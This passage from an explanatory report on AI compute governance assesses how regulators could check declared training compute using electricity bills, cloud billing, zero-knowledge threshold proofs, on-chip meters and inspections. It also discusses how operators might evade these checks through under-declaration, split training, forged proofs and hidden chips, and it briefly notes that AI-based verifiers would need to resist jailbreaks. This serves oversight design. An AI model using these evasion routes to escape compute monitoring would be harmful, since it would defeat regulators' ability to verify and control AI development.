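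A large site's electricity bill can expose a large lie. The operator described earlier runs 10,000 H100s at full speed for a quarter and declares a tenth of the true total. If an idle chip draws 100 watts, the declared usage implies about 3,500 megawatt-hours, but the meter would show about 15,300. The regulator couldn't tell from the meter alone what the chips had done, but the gap would give it reason to question the operator.

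The bill wouldn't help much with a lie of 20 percent. Chips waiting for data draw power without doing many operations, so an operator could plausibly explain a moderate excess. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that facilities already meter their power but that no published study quantifies how often power-based detection of training gives a false alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes finer checks that use sensors on the chips to look for declared workloads that run suspiciously slowly or use more power than they should. It lists unsolved technical problems with these checks, and the sensors would reveal more about the operator's work than a monthly bill does.

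Billing records provide another count of compute on rented chips. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of these records for monitoring as currently deployable. The provider and the customer hold matching records and have opposite interests in the price, so an operator that rented most of its compute would have to falsify its suppliers' records as well as its own. The records don't cover chips that a developer owns, and nobody combines them across providers.

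### What current proposals expect of proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs have a small place in recent work on verifying AI agreements. None of the six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* depends on them. The scheme protects secrets mainly with Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that runs an agreed program on private data, and with computer clusters that both parties secure physically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for an AI system that would examine sensitive data and output only a harmless final result. It estimates that this could be ready in one to four years. Such a system might help determine which operations belonged to which model, which a simple sum can't show. But it would give no mathematical guarantee, and the report says the models would need to resist jailbreaks (inputs designed to make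 them break their rules).

Cryptographers have proposed narrower proofs about training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes one in which a developer commits to a trained model and proves that it reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. The score doesn't measure compute, but a regulator would have reason to question the declared total if the model performed far better than others trained with the same amount.

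Trustworthy counters will take longer to develop than the circuits that would add up their readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-chip metering as still needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. If chip companies began now, most chips would have such meters sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a finding that mechanisms to enforce limits on chips are still largely policy proposals.

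*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a hardware cap that shuts a chip down once it has done a set number of operations, and warns that a developer could evade the cap by splitting the work. A threshold proof handles splitting better within one company, because it adds up the compute of all the company's chips, but it doesn't catch two companies that each stay under the limit while training one model together. The paper also calls for secure logs, and for audits or site inspections of high-risk operators.

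*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on how chips are used give high confidence only if they cover nearly all the relevant clusters. But it also predicts that violators will want access to monitored clusters, because those hold most of the compute. A violator might do research on a few hidden chips and then train the full model on registered ones. If so, a threshold proof would cover the stage that uses the most operations.

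*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that every party use the same design for the checking equipment. The design should be as simple as possible, open-source, vetted by all sides and perhaps developed jointly. The parties would scan the devices and take a random sample apart. These precautions are meant to keep anyone from hiding espionage or sabotage functions in the devices. The paper also gives reasons to doubt the security features built into AI chips, including the mixed record of such hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel component that had a high security certification.

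A threshold circuit could meet most of those requirements more easily than a chip could. Its source code can be public, anyone can rebuild the verifying key from that code if the setup needs no secret, and every operator can use the same version. Reviewers can read the whole circuit, so they don't need to take apart random samples as they would with chips.

### Precedents in measurement and arms control

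Regulators already approve software that measures things for legal purposes. The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive of 2014 covers devices such as fuel pumps, taximeters and household electricity meters. Independent bodies typically examine a design before the manufacturer can sell the device. Software that affects the measurement must be identifiable and secured, and tampering must leave evidence. The displayed total on a utility meter must not be resettable during use.

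These rules would also work well for enforcement. The fingerprint of an approved circuit or program would serve as its software identifier. A ban on resetting the total would rule out restarting a chip's counter partway through the quarter, although chips would then have to keep their totals through a crash.

Testing a circuit differs from testing a fuel pump. An inspector can run a known volume of fuel through a pump and compare it with the display. Running known readings through a circuit shows that honest totals come out right, but every faulty circuit in the table would have passed that test, so the test also has to include a determined attempt to cheat. A pump also has a customer who can notice a short measure.

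Arms control is a closer match for the relationship between the parties, since the inspected party may be determined to deceive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that, over decades of nuclear inspections, host-country representatives have accompanied inspectors continuously, which reassured the host that the inspectors weren't exceeding their mandate. Data centre inspections could work the same way.

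*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes its security standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency and argues that governance hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A proof that hides its witness doesn't meet this standard on its own, because a proof forged through a missing constraint can look exactly like an honest one. Filed fingerprints and retained logs would bring it closer to the standard, since a forger would have to produce a matching set of signed readings if the regulator asked for a new proof.

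### Sole evidence or one layer among several

A regulator might accept a valid threshold proof without further checks. The main argument for this is confidentiality, since a proof reveals one bit and every additional check reveals more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. Some companies might also agree to a proof but not to sensors or inspectors.

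The present alternative is also weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on figures that companies reported for their own compute, and had no independent technical way to check them. Requiring a proof instead of a bare statement would make lying harder, even if the circuit might have a flaw. The circuit could also be much better than those in the table, since Ironwood's developers have shown that a team can finish a machine-checked proof in months.

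A valid proof doesn't rule out unregistered chips or dishonest counters, and a machine-checked theorem still depends on a correct specification. An operator that has found a flaw in the proof system can confirm that a forged proof will pass before filing it, but it can't test whether an employee will talk or whether the regulator will compare its declared total with the electricity bill. Checks that the operator can't test in advance therefore deter it even if each is unreliable. If a whistleblower programme and a power check each independently caught 40 percent of operators whose forged proofs had passed, together they would catch 64 percent.

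Operators need not all face the same additional checks. An operator with a valid proof and an electricity bill consistent with it might only face an occasional random request for a second proof. A valid proof with a bill several times too high would justify a site visit, while a failed proof with a low bill would more likely result from a fault in the circuit or a lost reading. If a valid proof ended all enquiries, an operator that secretly knew of a flaw could train models of any size on its registered chips until someone else found the flaw.
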